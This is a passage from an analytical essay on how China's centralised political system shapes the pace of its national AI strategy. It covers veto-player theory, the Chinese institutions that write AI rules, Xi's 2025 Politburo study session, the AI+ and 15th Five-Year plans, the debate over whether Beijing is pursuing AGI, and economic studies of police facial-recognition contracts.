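# How centralised political authority shapes national AI strategy, and whether outside input can change its pace

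## What a government decides about AI, and who can change the decision

A national AI strategy is a government's set of decisions about how much money and computing power to put into artificial intelligence, which uses to promote, what rules developers must follow, and how much risk to accept. The American and Chinese strategies matter most for the technology as a whole because companies in those two countries build the most capable models.

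In the United States, a group of scientists or a few million citizens who want the country to develop AI more slowly or more carefully can try to persuade the president, Congress, a state legislature, a court, the voters or the AI companies. None of these can settle the matter alone for the whole country. China is a party-state, meaning that the ruling party's bodies direct the ministries. Final authority over AI rests with the few people at the top of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has the last word. Chinese scientists therefore need to convince only him, though getting his attention may be hard.

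Xi and the party can more or less ignore their own rules, but companies still obey China's AI rules while they are in force, and someone has to draft them. Some foreign commentators overlook this and conclude that the rules are meaningless. A writer for CIRSD, a foreign-policy institute, calls that conclusion a trap because it stops people from examining what the rules contain and how officials came to write them. Drafting is one stage at which outside input might influence the rules. Outside input here means advice, pressure or information from people without final authority, whether they are experts, firms, citizens, judges or foreign governments.

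### Three kinds of pace

"Slow down AI" is an ambiguous request, because at least three things have a speed.

Frontier pace is how fast the most capable models improve. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks it with an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. At this pace, a developer quickly loses its place if it pauses. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. It fell because rivals had released newer models.

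Deployment pace is how fast people put AI to use across the economy and government. China can rank ahead of the United States on this measure, although the United States usually leads. The Next Web (2026) reported that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, compared with 34,200 in the United States, even though private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Both comparisons are imperfect because many factory robots use very little AI and the private investment figures exclude Chinese state spending.

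Rule-making pace is how fast officials write and change binding rules and standards. When the CIRSD writer complained about foreign commentators, China already had AI regulations, while the European Union's AI Act was still pending. China had moved more slowly on rules between 2017, when the government published its national AI development plan, and early 2020, a period the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era".

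A government can push one of these and hold back another because they depend on different things. Better frontier models require advanced chips, money and a small number of very good researchers. Deployment depends on many factory managers and hospital directors deciding to buy, and rules depend mostly on officials agreeing. Leaders may also care about one much more than the others. Kyle Chan, testifying to a US House committee on China in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. On his account, they want a general-purpose technology to spread through manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, which is the purpose of a national programme called "AI Plus". The same leadership worries about what AI might do to its hold on politics. ABC News reported that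 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned in September 2026 of AI-made fake audio and video spreading "political rumors" on a massive scale. A government with these priorities can move quickly both to deploy AI in factories and to make rules for chatbots.

The Chinese government also only partly controls frontier pace, because American-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese firms. Changing one kind of pace need not change another. Campaigners could win a rule requiring companies to label AI-generated video, for example, without slowing the improvement of the models.

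As of late 2026, the United States leads at the frontier and China follows some months behind. In Epoch AI's data up to early 2026, every frontier model since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute has since estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which outside developers can run and modify, lag by four to seven months. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap may reach nine months.

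### Who has to agree

A political system is centralised if one party or ruler can set and reverse national policy without the consent of an independent body. It is pluralistic if elections, legislatures, courts, regional governments and a free press can independently affect or block policy. Most countries fall somewhere between the two.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives some reason not to sort countries into two groups. It traces the histories of six AI systems, most of them for surveillance or policing, in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, in varying mixtures, though they had expected these features to differ a good deal between regimes. Systems directed by executive authorities, especially security and military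 ones, often escaped formal oversight. The cases show that parts of a pluralistic country can be quite centralised, but not how common this is, since there are only six and the researchers chose them partly because enough public documentation existed in English. Centralisation can also vary with the decision. An American president can tighten controls on chip exports by executive action but needs Congress to pass a statute.

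The political scientist George Tsebelis makes the scale more exact in *Veto Players* (2002) by identifying who has to agree before current policy, the status quo, can change. Each such person or body is a veto player. Some get the role from a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate. Others get it from politics, like the parties in a European coalition government. The "winset" of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it. If the winset is small or empty, policy stays roughly where it is, which Tsebelis calls policy stability. Stability tends to increase when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

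For example, suppose the strictness of a country's AI rules is measured from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a near-total ban), and current policy is at 3. Each veto player has an ideal point *x* and prefers whichever policy is closer to it, so the player accepts a new policy *p* only if |*p* − *x*| < |3 − *x*|.

If the present policy is 3, a single ruler whose ideal is 7 prefers anything above 3 to it, and he picks 7 because nobody can stop him. If there are instead two veto players with ideals of 2 and 8, the first accepts only policies between 1 and 3, and the second accepts only policies above 3. No change is acceptable to both, so policy stays at 3, even though neither is happy with it.

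A ruler's freedom to act quickly can help people who want strict rules and can influence him, but it also lets him reverse the policy quickly. If growth slows or a rival pulls ahead, his ideal might fall from 7 to 2. Policy would then fall to 2 as well, which is laxer than where it started.

Cautious policy can persist in a pluralistic system for the same reason that lax policy can. Suppose the two veto players have ideals of 6 and 8, and policy is back at 3. Both now accept anything above 3 and below 9, so the outcome depends on who writes the proposal, the player Tsebelis calls the agenda setter. If the agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the result is that player's own ideal, either 6 or 8. Suppose it is 6, and the first player's ideal later drops to 2. That player would like to loosen the rules, but the other, still at 8, accepts nothing below 6, so policy stays at 6.

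Counting veto players can mislead, though. Adding a third veto player with an ideal of 7 to the pair at 6 and 8 changes nothing, because the newcomer accepts everything that the other two both accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A country with a dozen bodies that hold formal vetoes but want the same thing might still behave like a country with one ruler. Tsebelis also says only that a system with a single veto player *may* be unstable, since a ruler who never changes his mind will leave policy alone for decades.

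Tsebelis tested the theory on laws about working hours and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, which passed more laws overall but few that changed much. This is decent support for the theory, but it comes entirely from democracies. Applying the theory to China requires guessing the policy preferences of people who do not publish competing manifestos. Tsebelis also declines to say whether quick or slow change is better, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

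Because AI models keep improving, a rule that stays unchanged for two years covers far more capable models at the end than at the start. Deadlock between veto players therefore leaves the pace of frontier development to whoever already sets it, which in the United States mostly means the companies.

### How decisions in China depart from the one-ruler picture

Unlike the single ruler in the example, no ruler of a large country reads every file and carries out his own orders. Scholars of China have spent some forty years studying how this work gets done.

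Kenneth Lieberthal, Michel Oksenberg and David Lampton developed the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism" after the reforms of the late 1970s gave foreign researchers access to Chinese officials. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) describes authority as fragmented "below the very peak" of the system. A big project often needs the agreement of several bodies that can't give each other orders, so they bargain, and each has an effective veto over the rest. The reforms encouraged this bargaining because local governments gained funds of their own and officials had less to fear if they argued for a losing proposal.

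In the example, two ministries whose preferred policies are 2 and 8 can keep policy at 3, even in a centralised system, until someone above them takes an interest and moves it to 7. While the top leaders are busy elsewhere, the useful person for a scientist with a safety proposal to persuade may be a ministry official, and the obstacle may be a different ministry.

Lieberthal himself pointed out that the evidence for the fragmented authoritarianism model came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, and that no foreign scholar had regular access to anyone at the rank of minister or above. The model is also over thirty years old. In *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping* (December 2024), Perry argues that Xi set out to replace fragmented authoritarianism with what she calls "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined party answers to one leader. He chairs many of the central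 commissions meant to settle disputes between agencies, and his anti-corruption campaign has punished more than four million officials. Yet the biography of Xi that Perry reviews reports that lower levels still evade central policies, and that Xi himself complains about it. Researchers writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs prefer the term "flexible authoritarianism", at least for foreign policy, in which the leaders set broad goals and let state agencies work out the operations within unwritten limits.

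AI policy shows signs of both fusion and delegation. Xi gave instructions on AI at a Politburo session on 25 April 2025, and by 3 June the industry ministry had met to turn them into a roadmap for building AI into industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Those dates show that going from instruction to plan took under six weeks, but not how soon factories changed anything. The leadership also has many firms to steer. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese labs, so an order to slow down would have to reach all of those Chinese labs, and they would have to keep following it.

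While fragmented authoritarianism concerns people inside the state, another line of research deals with people outside it. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (He and Warren, 2011), which introduced the phrase, describes Chinese rulers who invite discussion while keeping power concentrated. Officials listen to arguments and are sometimes persuaded, but they still make the decision.

*Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) gives many examples of public consultation under one-party rule. The city of Haining keeps a pool of a hundred jurors, forty of them ordinary citizens, who vote on whether grievances against the government are justified. In Wenling, residents have debated the local budget since 2005. The number of official documents on public hearings in a Peking University database rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then settled at around 1,500, though more documents don't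 necessarily mean that officials listened more. Consultation serves rulers' own interests by giving them information that subordinates would otherwise withhold, moving protest into forums the party controls, and spreading the blame for painful decisions.

These cases are a limited guide to AI policy for two reasons. They are mostly local and mostly about budgets, land and compensation, which are very different from a national decision on frontier models. Political elites also choose what is discussed and where. An expert might have real influence over how a ministry tests chatbots for dangerous answers but no chance to ask whether the country should be building larger models.

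### How to tell whether outside input mattered

Consultation is easier to observe than influence. The sociologist Talcott Parsons defined influence as getting others to make the decision one wants without paying or threatening them, a definition that He and Warren borrow. It covers a scientist's briefing but leaves out lawsuits, lost elections and export bans, which also change decisions. A comparison of political systems therefore has to count pressure as well as persuasion.

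Outside input can have four effects. It can get leaders to take up a subject they had been ignoring, change the text of a rule or plan, bring a decision forward or delay it, or change how fast people actually develop AI. For each effect, one also has to ask whether the change would have happened anyway.

Suppose Chinese scientists warn of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and a year later a national standard contains a paragraph on it. The scientists may have caused the change, or officials may have already drafted the paragraph and invited those scientists because the scientists agreed with it. The second explanation is a real possibility wherever rulers choose whom to consult. Earlier drafts and their dates help to distinguish the two explanations, as do cases where equally eminent people asked for something and didn't get it.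 In a centralised system the drafts are often secret. American drafts are easier to obtain, but so many people press for changes at once that it's hard to tell who influenced the result.

The effects of outside input on the speed of AI development are the hardest to establish. When people publicly called for a slowdown of frontier AI in 2026, Chinese labs were already facing export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Ahmed lists all three as reasons why Chinese models may fall further behind. If they do in 2027, a shortage of chips will be a more likely cause than the public calls for a slowdown, unless there is evidence that a lab had the chips and chose not to use them.

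## How the Chinese Communist Party sets the direction for AI

Xi Jinping has final authority over Chinese AI policy but writes very little of it. His statements about AI bind companies only after passing through the party's commissions, the State Council (China's cabinet) and one or more ministries. Officials at each level can add detail, narrow the meaning or do nothing.

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, mapped these levels in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after Xi and President Trump met in May 2026 and agreed to open official talks on AI. He wanted to identify which Chinese officials the Americans should hope to meet in those talks.

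### The institutions, from the top down

Four members of the Politburo Standing Committee matter most for AI: Xi Jinping, the premier Li Qiang, Xi's chief of staff Cai Qi, and the executive vice premier Ding Xuexiang. They set priorities and approve the big decisions. They also occasionally meet outsiders, though it's hard to know what effect these meetings have. In October 2026 Ding discussed AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, which Tim Cook chairs. *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported Ding's views on developing and governing AI, but from the visitors it reported only praise for China's achievements and a wish to keep working there.

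Party commissions come next. Cai Qi chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a job Xi used to hold. Ding chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. Xi still chairs the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. Li Qiang is his deputy there, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office.

The leaders who sit on party commissions are busy and need staff, and government bodies fill that role, which blurs the line between party and state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doubles as the office of the cyberspace commission, and the Ministry of Science and Technology does the same for the science commission. A CAC official who wants a decision from the top can therefore reach Cai Qi fairly directly.

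The State Council issues the main national development plans. It can also issue regulations without the legislature's approval, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025). But ministries and agencies write almost all AI regulations. The table follows Sheehan's map.

| Body | Its work on AI | Leaders and party bodies above it |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labelling; registers and tests models; guides the standards committee TC260 | Cai Qi |
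| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; plans computing and data infrastructure | He Lifeng, Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises leaders on long-term science strategy; funds major projects | Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses; does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules and co-signs them | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier |
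| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Handles AI diplomacy, through its arms control department | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Represents China among AI safety institutes | Reportedly the NDRC |

Sheehan warns that outsiders find the turf wars in this system very hard to interpret, and that parts of his account are "(informed) speculation". He doesn't label each part, but he hedges most about the NDRC. He has heard, but can't confirm, that one of its deputy heads leads a cross-government working group on AI. People have told him that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, although the association is formally outside the government. He also doesn't know what the NDRC's ties to three senior leaders amount to. Who signed which regulation is more certain, because the signatures are public.

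According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the ministries often choose their own policy tools without direct input from the State Council or the Standing Committee, and neither Xi nor the party seems to intervene in the specifics. The science and industry ministries usually want looser rules than the CAC. The ministries are still not independent, because party committees sit inside them and most senior officials are party members who can probably guess what the Standing Committee would reject.

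### What changed in 2023

Much of this arrangement is recent. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after 2017, and the Cyberspace Administration of China overtook it after 2020. In 2023 the party changed the agencies' order of influence twice more, once publicly and once privately.

The public change was the return of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which moved science policy from a State Council ministry to a party body. The ministry, now the commission's office, gave up side duties such as agricultural science to concentrate on long-term strategy and "chokepoint" technologies, which foreign governments can withhold. People in China have described the ministry to Sheehan as their version of the White House science office. It moved closer to the leadership but lost influence over regulation. It had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews of research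 in sensitive fields, including AI, but the industry ministry led the work on the final rules in 2025.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed China's leaders, who apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the government. They did not announce this, but there is decent indirect evidence for it. When the government issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, the NDRC signed second, behind the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and ahead of five other bodies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that signature order is one measure of a ministry's influence. The paper also describes a new requirement that officials assess how regulations affect the economy, particularly business confidence.

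In the same year, the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to promote the use of data, which the CAC had mostly restricted. The new agency's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

These changes are good evidence that the leaders can rearrange control of AI policy without anybody else's consent, but weaker evidence that the new arrangement works. Outsiders don't know how the NDRC coordinates the ministries or how well, and a coordinator with no public mandate may struggle to overrule a regulator that answers to Xi's chief of staff. In 2024, when officials debated whether to create an AI safety institute, parts of the bureaucracy reportedly competed to run it. The result was CnAISDA, an association of existing institutions, and Sheehan can't tell whether it has any power that its members lacked.

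Even specialists have trouble predicting which government bodies will gain influence. In April 2025, Qiao-Franco and van Beek expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence as the leadership turned towards growth. A year later, Sheehan wrote that the planning agency had gained the most and that the science ministry had only an indirect role in regulation.

### How a signal becomes a rule

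The Politburo generally meets once a month to discuss policy. About every six weeks it also holds a "collective study session" on a single subject, at which Xi gives a speech. An outside expert usually lectures first, but *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, People's Daily Online's official list of sessions, includes several at which members only reported on their own reading and work. The subjects range from world trade rules to border defence. Only one of the first twenty sessions after the present Politburo took office in October 2022 was about AI.

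A study session has no legal force, but ministries and companies learn from it what Xi wants and then have to decide how to respond.

A plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee, carries more formal weight but can be just as vague. In July 2024, the Third Plenum's decision included a line about establishing a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and Sheehan note that months then passed without clear signs of a government-connected safety institute.

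Five-year plans take longer and involve more people. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* follows the latest one through 2025. In July, the Politburo put the plan on the agenda for the October plenum, and in September it heard a report on opinions about the draft from inside and outside the party. The legislature passed the finished plan on 12 March 2026, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

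Each State Council plan applies the general direction to one field. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call these plans "wish lists" because they set goals and leave the means to ministries. Ministries then write action plans, standards and regulations. Of these, companies can be fined only for breaking the regulations.

Central government plans can also stall before they become law. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both included sending a draft AI law to the legislature. In March 2026, the legislature's leaders still promised only more "legislative research" on AI. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) concluded that no comprehensive law was imminent.

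### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on the development and supervision of AI, the first on the subject since October 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the fullest public account. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture and made suggestions, the Politburo members discussed them, and Xi spoke.

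He began with self-reliance, saying that China had to "face disparities head-on", master advanced chips and basic software, and build a system of AI hardware and software that it could control itself. He listed China's advantages in applying AI as plentiful data, a complete industrial base and a huge market, and said that companies should lead the work of putting AI into industry. He then said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", so officials should speed up work on laws and ethical rules and build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

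Specialists in DigiChina's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about how much of this was new. Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was struck by how closely the speech matched earlier ones, given how much the technology had changed. Xinhua did not mention large language models in its account, and Zheng was an older kind of machine learning researcher who worked on computer vision. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the speech contained Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far, and expected regulation to follow soon.

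Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, took a middle position. They thought the speech amplified existing policy without changing its direction, and doubted that it would make anyone work much faster. The word "unprecedented" was new, and a whole paragraph on safety was unusual at this level. But Xi had already asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in 2018, and the agencies that write standards already had detailed workplans.

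Later documents mostly support them. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 used nearly the same words about monitoring, warning and emergency response, and so did the five-year plan of March 2026. The AI+ plan also included Xi's description of AI as an "international public good".

However, officials changed the text around Xi's words. AI+ puts them beside a short list of risks (opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias) and a recommendation of "industry self-discipline". The five-year plan lists data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples. Neither list includes loss of control. Xi had named no particular risk, so the drafters could repeat him faithfully and still choose fairly ordinary ones. Neither document sets a date by which the monitoring system must exist.

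The idea was not originally Xi's. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a revision of the national emergency plan two months before the session. Most likely, officials had the idea first, someone put it into Xi's speech, and it then returned to officials with his authority behind it. A safety measure may therefore have a better chance of entering a Chinese national plan if it first appears in a minor document.

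The legislature made one binding change in 2025, when it added language on AI safety to the Cybersecurity Law. It's hard to say whether it would have done so without the speech.

### Three plans compared

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find little concern for managing risk in the AI policies of those years.

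AI+ began as a slogan. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan still called it a "policy meme" that local governments and companies could rally around but that gave no ministry a task. That changed with a plan that the leadership approved on 31 July, according to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, and that the government published on 26 August.

In that plan the State Council (2025) set out six fields for AI: science, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. It wants "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. This time the State Council publicly named the NDRC as coordinator. The last of the plan's fourteen numbered headings is on safety.

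The percentage targets are easier to meet than they look. The plan doesn't define penetration, and AI-equipped smartphones count as smart devices, so manufacturers could bring China much of the way to the targets by selling new phones.

Sector plans followed for manufacturing and education. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, sets goals of 1,000 "benchmark" enterprises and the deep use of three to five general-purpose models in manufacturing. The *“AI + Education” Action Plan*, also translated by CSET, cites AI+ as part of its basis.

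The five-year plan for 2026–2030 covers the whole economy, and AI appears in much of it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. (The newsletter aisafetychina counted 30, presumably by a stricter rule.) The 2021 plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is mostly about applying it. EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists twenty headline indicators, none specifically about AI. The closest is a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, which the planners marked "anticipatory". They reserved "binding" for indicators such as grain capacity and carbon emissions.

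The new plan is the most detailed of the three on safety. It includes stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. It also repeatedly addresses jobs, with plans to monitor AI's effects on the labour market and help workers who need retraining.

Readers have described the plan's tone in opposite ways. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written shortly before the legislature adopted the plan, described an all-in embrace of AI with a lot of hype. These descriptions can both be right, because the planners expect AI to change nearly every industry but say little about making the best models much better.

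AI+ and its factory plan set numerical targets for how many devices, firms and factories use AI, so officials can miss a target for the pace of deployment. No comparable target exists for the pace of frontier AI development, or for how soon the promised safety systems must work. Officials therefore give up little by accepting an adviser's request for another safety clause, whereas agreeing to slower adoption would mean missing a deadline.

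The direction has not changed since then. On 30 July 2026 the Politburo again resolved to deepen AI+ and improve the system for governing AI, according to Yicai's *中共中央政治局会议* (2026).

### Applications or artificial general intelligence?

Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI). By contrast, Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, that the party has worked towards AGI since 2017 and no longer hides it.

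The State Council's 2017 plan listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research topics. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted parts of the AI frontier. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui and Inner Mongolia held competitions in general AI, and some of Anhui's winners could get large subsidies. Shanghai launched its own programme in April 2025, the same month Xi told the Politburo to win the advantage in AI.

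Johnson accepts that Beijing cares about applications. He thinks applications and frontier research support each other, because applications bring in money and political legitimacy, while research gives China a capability that no foreign government can take away. On this view, asking which one Beijing prefers makes no sense.

The local evidence is the best part of Johnson's case, because local officials used the term "general artificial intelligence", founded institutes and spent money. His evidence from AI+ is weaker. The term appears nowhere in it, and he infers the aim from its targets for smart devices and agents, which phones could largely satisfy. According to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, the State Council stopped short of pursuing AGI but had ambitions beyond immediate applications.

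Other specialists interpret the same record differently. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, pointed out in DigiChina's 2025 forum that after ChatGPT's release the government had worked on market reforms and wider access to computing power and data, rather than handing its key resources to a few chosen AGI champions. She concluded that Beijing thinks it can win through AI adoption. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society stressed competition much more. He thought China's leaders feared falling behind as the United States raced for AGI, and he summed up their mood as "game on for AI supremacy".

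The five-year plan then lent some support to Johnson's view. One clause refers to "exploring pathways towards general AI", wording very close to a phrase Beijing's city government had used three years earlier. According to aisafetychina, no major national policy document had used the term since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its goals for brain science.

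Still, the mention of AGI is one undated clause in a long list. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", without the American idea of a machine that thinks like a person. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, noted in DigiChina's 2026 forum that the premier's annual work report, which covers the coming year, does not mention AGI. She thinks Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not worth betting everything on.

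China's spending on computing power is a better guide to its leaders' priorities than their vocabulary. Advanced chips are scarce, and a chip training a frontier model can't run a hospital's diagnostic software at the same time. If the leaders had put AGI first, they would probably be concentrating chips in a few very large clusters, but the five-year plan includes only feasibility studies for these. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a bigger effort to pool computing power nationally and send work to underused data centres. This suggests that the government is putting applications first while keeping AGI open as a possibility. These priorities could change if chips became plentiful.

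Chinese companies can pursue AGI whether or not the Politburo makes it a priority. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create it. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The party has so far let both men express these views publicly.

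## How central direction speeds up or slows down AI in China

China's leaders speed up or slow down AI by changing what mayors, investors, police chiefs and company founders stand to gain or lose from working on it. This has worked much better for deploying AI than for developing frontier models, where a shortage of chips limits what Beijing can achieve by giving orders.

### Local competition and state money

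After China released its national AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to companies and skilled workers. Singer and Sheehan describe these local governments as competing to become national AI hubs. Local officials want to attract investment and look competent to their superiors, so the leadership can prompt a lot of activity without giving detailed instructions.

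In 2025, the startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models, despite heavy debts. Doctors used them to help plan treatment, and officials used them to look for missing people. Liaoning, a province in the north-east, planned to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, centred on Shenyang and Dalian.

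This competition speeds up deployment, though probably by less than the announcements suggest, because officials can take credit for a project before anyone knows whether the software is useful. It also encourages provinces to duplicate each other's work. Singer and Sheehan think it would make no economic sense for every province to train its own frontier model. Open models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen partly solve this problem, since a province can take a free model and pay only to adapt it to local uses.

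The state also invests directly. Chinese governments have run venture capital funds since 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 they created an average of 238 new ones a year. The 2017 plan turned this system towards AI. Because state funds are less concentrated on the coast than private ones, they could bring AI money to inland areas that private investors ignored.

China's share of the world's equity investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. The State Council's AI plan probably doesn't explain the rise, since it was only published in July 2017 and much of the money came from private and foreign investors. Political enthusiasm doesn't always attract those investors. In the first quarter of 2025, while officials were celebrating DeepSeek, venture capital funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half from a year earlier.

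### Police contracts and police data

The best quantitative evidence that state demand speeds up AI comes from facial recognition, which Chinese police use to monitor citizens. A company that wins a police contract may get access to large amounts of video from street cameras. It can train its software on the video and then use that software in products for other customers, such as a system that tracks shoppers through a store. But the contract also takes up engineers' time, so the company might release fewer commercial products.

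Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, measured which effect was bigger. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to find those the firms had won. They then counted the new software each firm registered with the industry ministry. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the area that issued it had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

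The economists studied only firms that had won a police contract, because the police probably pick better firms and comparing them with firms that had no contracts would be misleading. They compared how output changed after a data-rich first contract with how it changed after a data-scarce one. Allowing for each firm's usual output and for industry-wide trends, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products after three years, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, and equals 20.2% of what firms had typically produced before their first contract. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9%.

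Firms with data-rich contracts were also older and better funded, and had already released more software, so they might have pulled ahead without the contracts. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the estimate. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most, also barely changed it.

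Some caution is still warranted because the economists inferred how much data a firm received from the number of cameras, without observing the data itself. They also counted products without measuring their quality, and the program that sorted products into commercial and government software was right only about 72% of the time. The gap between the groups also grew unevenly, falling from about one product after a year to half a product at eighteen months (too little to distinguish from zero) before becoming large in the third year.

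Police in China responded to local unrest by buying modestly more facial-recognition AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched police purchases to 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of news events. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is very roughly 0.7 of an extra contract after a quarter with 18 extra incidents.

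Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as a city growing quickly. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from combinations of 18 weather measures and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. With unrest predicted this way, the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. These higher estimates deserve less weight than the original 0.20, because the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across a hundred splits was 0.24. Weather alone also predicted unrest poorly.

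Police purchases of facial-recognition AI seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that tends to bring people onto the streets led to less unrest in areas where the police already had more of this technology. AI owned by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no such difference.

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first police contract from an area with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had released around ten more products, an increase of 48.6%, and were about three times as likely to have begun exporting. Firms without contracts did not appear to lose out. The economists acknowledge that the new products were mostly small advances, and they don't claim that China's success in AI comes mainly from repression.

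Both studies end before ChatGPT's release and concern an earlier kind of AI that needs the sort of data the police collect. A language model learns mostly from text, and its developer needs far more computing power, so a police contract would help much less. Health records might be a closer parallel, since a developer of medical AI may have no private source as good. State demand can give companies a reason to release more products, and sometimes the data to make them, but there is no comparable evidence that it brings better frontier models sooner.

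### Data centres without enough chips

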